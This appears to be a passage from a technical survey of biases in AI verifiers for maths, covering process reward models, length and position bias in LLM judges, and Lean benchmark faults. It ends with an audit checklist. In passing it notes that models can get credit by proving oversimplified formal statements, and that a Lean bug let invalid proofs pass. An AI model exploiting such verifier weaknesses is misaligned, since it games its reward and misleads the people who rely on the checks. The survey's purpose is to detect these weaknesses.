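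*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces these models' leniency to their training data. In PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A model that learns to label each step separately can do well on such data by favouring "correct".

PRISM aims to reduce bias in a verifier by training it on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution. If r₊ is the score of the correct step and r₋ that of the wrong one, the loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), which falls as r₊ rises relative to r₋. PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and labelled them wrong because they come too early. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones and discards pairs in which the model already scores the wrong step higher, so it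 skips some of the worst cases of over-crediting.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Separate labels, enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairs, smaller data | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The second row casts some doubt on the explanation. The paired data contain as many wrong steps as correct ones, yet ordinary training on them barely reduced false acceptance. The imbalance may still contribute to the problem.

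PRISM may also have made the model stricter without making it much better at telling right steps from wrong ones. The signal-detection measure d′, which measures that ability separately from strictness, is about 1.2 both before and after training. Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off across a range of cut-offs. On ProcessBench, however, the combined F1 score rose by 0.6 points on school-level problems and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the three harder sets. On one Olympiad set, the model recognised 72.6% of correct solutions after training, down from 85.5%.

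The early-step rule could explain some of these false rejections. In the solution of √(x+3) = x − 3, a solver may validly skip the expansion in Step 1 and go straight from Step 0 to "x = 1 or x = 6", but the rule would label that continuation wrong.

PRISM did help when used as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, which scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original reward model. But the 31.2% matches the result of a training run that *Checking the Checkers* describes, in which the solver started at 71.1%. If it is the same run, the solver's accuracy still fell sharply with PRISM, though by less than with the original reward model.

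### Separating bias from quality statistically

A developer might hope to estimate a judge's length bias from its verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that ordinary comparisons do not contain the necessary information. Their model adds a length term to the formula that *DIAL* uses for position bias:

log(p / (1 − p)) = q₁ − q₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + k,

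where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first solution, q is a solution's quality, x is 1 for a long solution and 0 for a short one, c is the length bias, and k is the preference for first place.

Suppose a long solution beats a short one 73% of the time and order has no effect. The log-odds of the long solution winning are then about 1. The long solution may be better by 1 with no length bias (c = 0), or the two may be equally good with c = 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and the same is true for a whole collection of solutions, because adding any amount to the quality of every long solution and subtracting it from c changes no prediction. In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting up to 26 times as many comparisons gave no further information about c. The position bias k, however, can be measured by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

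Statistical corrections for length bias assume that length and quality are unrelated. In simulations, correcting began to do harm once the correlation between the two passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. The assumption is risky in mathematics, where length and correctness are often related.

The length bias c can be estimated by having the judge compare a long and a short version of the same solution. The quality terms cancel, and asking in both orders removes the order bias k. If the judge prefers the longer version 73% of the time, c is about 1, so the two solutions in the example are equally good, assuming the length bias is similar for other solutions.

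A few trusted labels can at least show whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues keep a correction only if it agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected verdicts do. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests, although the true rate could be as high as 6% of item sets. When the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40.

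Fifteen judges each compared 30 factual answers of known quality, built from true and false statements, to find the five that were entirely true. An answer's length was unrelated to its quality. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Length bias c | Best answers found | After correction | Answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% | 5 |
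| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% | 3 |

Xu and colleagues describe length bias as strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The contrast is clear, but "absent" is too strong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a correction can't improve the accuracy of a judge that already finds every best answer. The answers were also not mathematical. Judges without length bias could still have position bias. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's k of 1.36 implies that it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time.

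### Human checks and formal proofs

After deployment, when most solutions have no label, people can estimate a verifier's error rates by checking a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include rejected solutions as well as accepted ones, because neither error rate can be calculated from accepted solutions alone. Suppose a verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 solutions, and spot checks find that 10% of the accepted and 80% of the rejected ones are wrong. That implies the verifier accepted 70 wrong solutions and rejected 240, so its false acceptance rate is 70 out of 310, or 23%. It also rejected 60 of the 690 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of 9%.

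Even if all 60 accepted solutions in a sample are correct, as many as 5% of the rest could still be wrong. Model-written notes can speed up checking. Dekoninck and colleagues gave experts a model's list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict, and the experts said it helped them find errors. The experts' agreement with the model that wrote the notes did not change significantly.

A formal proof checker such as Lean gives much stronger evidence, but only about the formal statement it checks, which may differ from the original claim. For example, someone could formalise the conclusion of the flawed solution of √(x+3) = x − 3 as "if √(x+3) = x − 3, then x = 1 or x = 6". That statement is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it doesn't imply that 1 is a solution. A faithful formalisation of the correct answer is "√(x+3) = x − 3 if and only if x = 6".

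Such mismatches occur in published benchmarks. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates. Some faults came from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by zero is 0. In other cases, the formal statement left out part of the question. A model that proves an oversimplified statement still gets full credit, as *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out.

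Automatic translation can introduce a bias towards acceptance. Experts who reviewed *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student's small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, stopped the Lean statement from compiling. The system corrected the mistake, so Lean checked a step that the student had not written. A reviewer should therefore pay most attention to steps that the translator had to revise.

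A bug in older versions of the proof-checking software Lean let at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear to pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version, listing the axioms that each proof relies on, and forbidding shortcuts that bypass Lean's core checker.

### Auditing a verifier before use

1. Fix the marking standard, prompt, model version, reasoning setting, cut-off and voting rule. Report all of them, with the number of calls per solution.
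2. Collect correct and wrong solutions from the solver that the verifier will check, and have people label the reasoning as well as the answer. Report how many there are of each kind and how often two labellers agree.
3. Run the verifier several times on every solution. Report the false acceptance and false rejection rates with their margins of error, and how often repeated verdicts differ. Have the verifier solve the problems without seeing a solution, and report its accuracy.
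4. If the verifier compares solutions, run the swap test. Report the flip rate and its direction for pairs with exactly one correct solution, next to the rate of change when the order stays the same.
5. Run the paired-rewrite test and the reverse test. Report both error rates before and after the rewrite, and the effect of the inserted errors. For a process reward model, add the changes in step scores and in the combined score.
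6. Compare the verifier's treatment of its own wrong solutions with its treatment of other models' wrong solutions to the same problems. Report both acceptance rates and the number of problems.
7. If a bias is large enough to matter, apply a remedy and repeat the affected tests on new problems. Report both error rates before and after, along with the added cost.
8. Try the verifier in its intended role. For selection, report accuracy at the planned number of candidates beside that of a majority vote. For training, report both error rates on the solver's current solutions at regular intervals. Repeat the audit whenever the solver, the verifier or the prompt changes.
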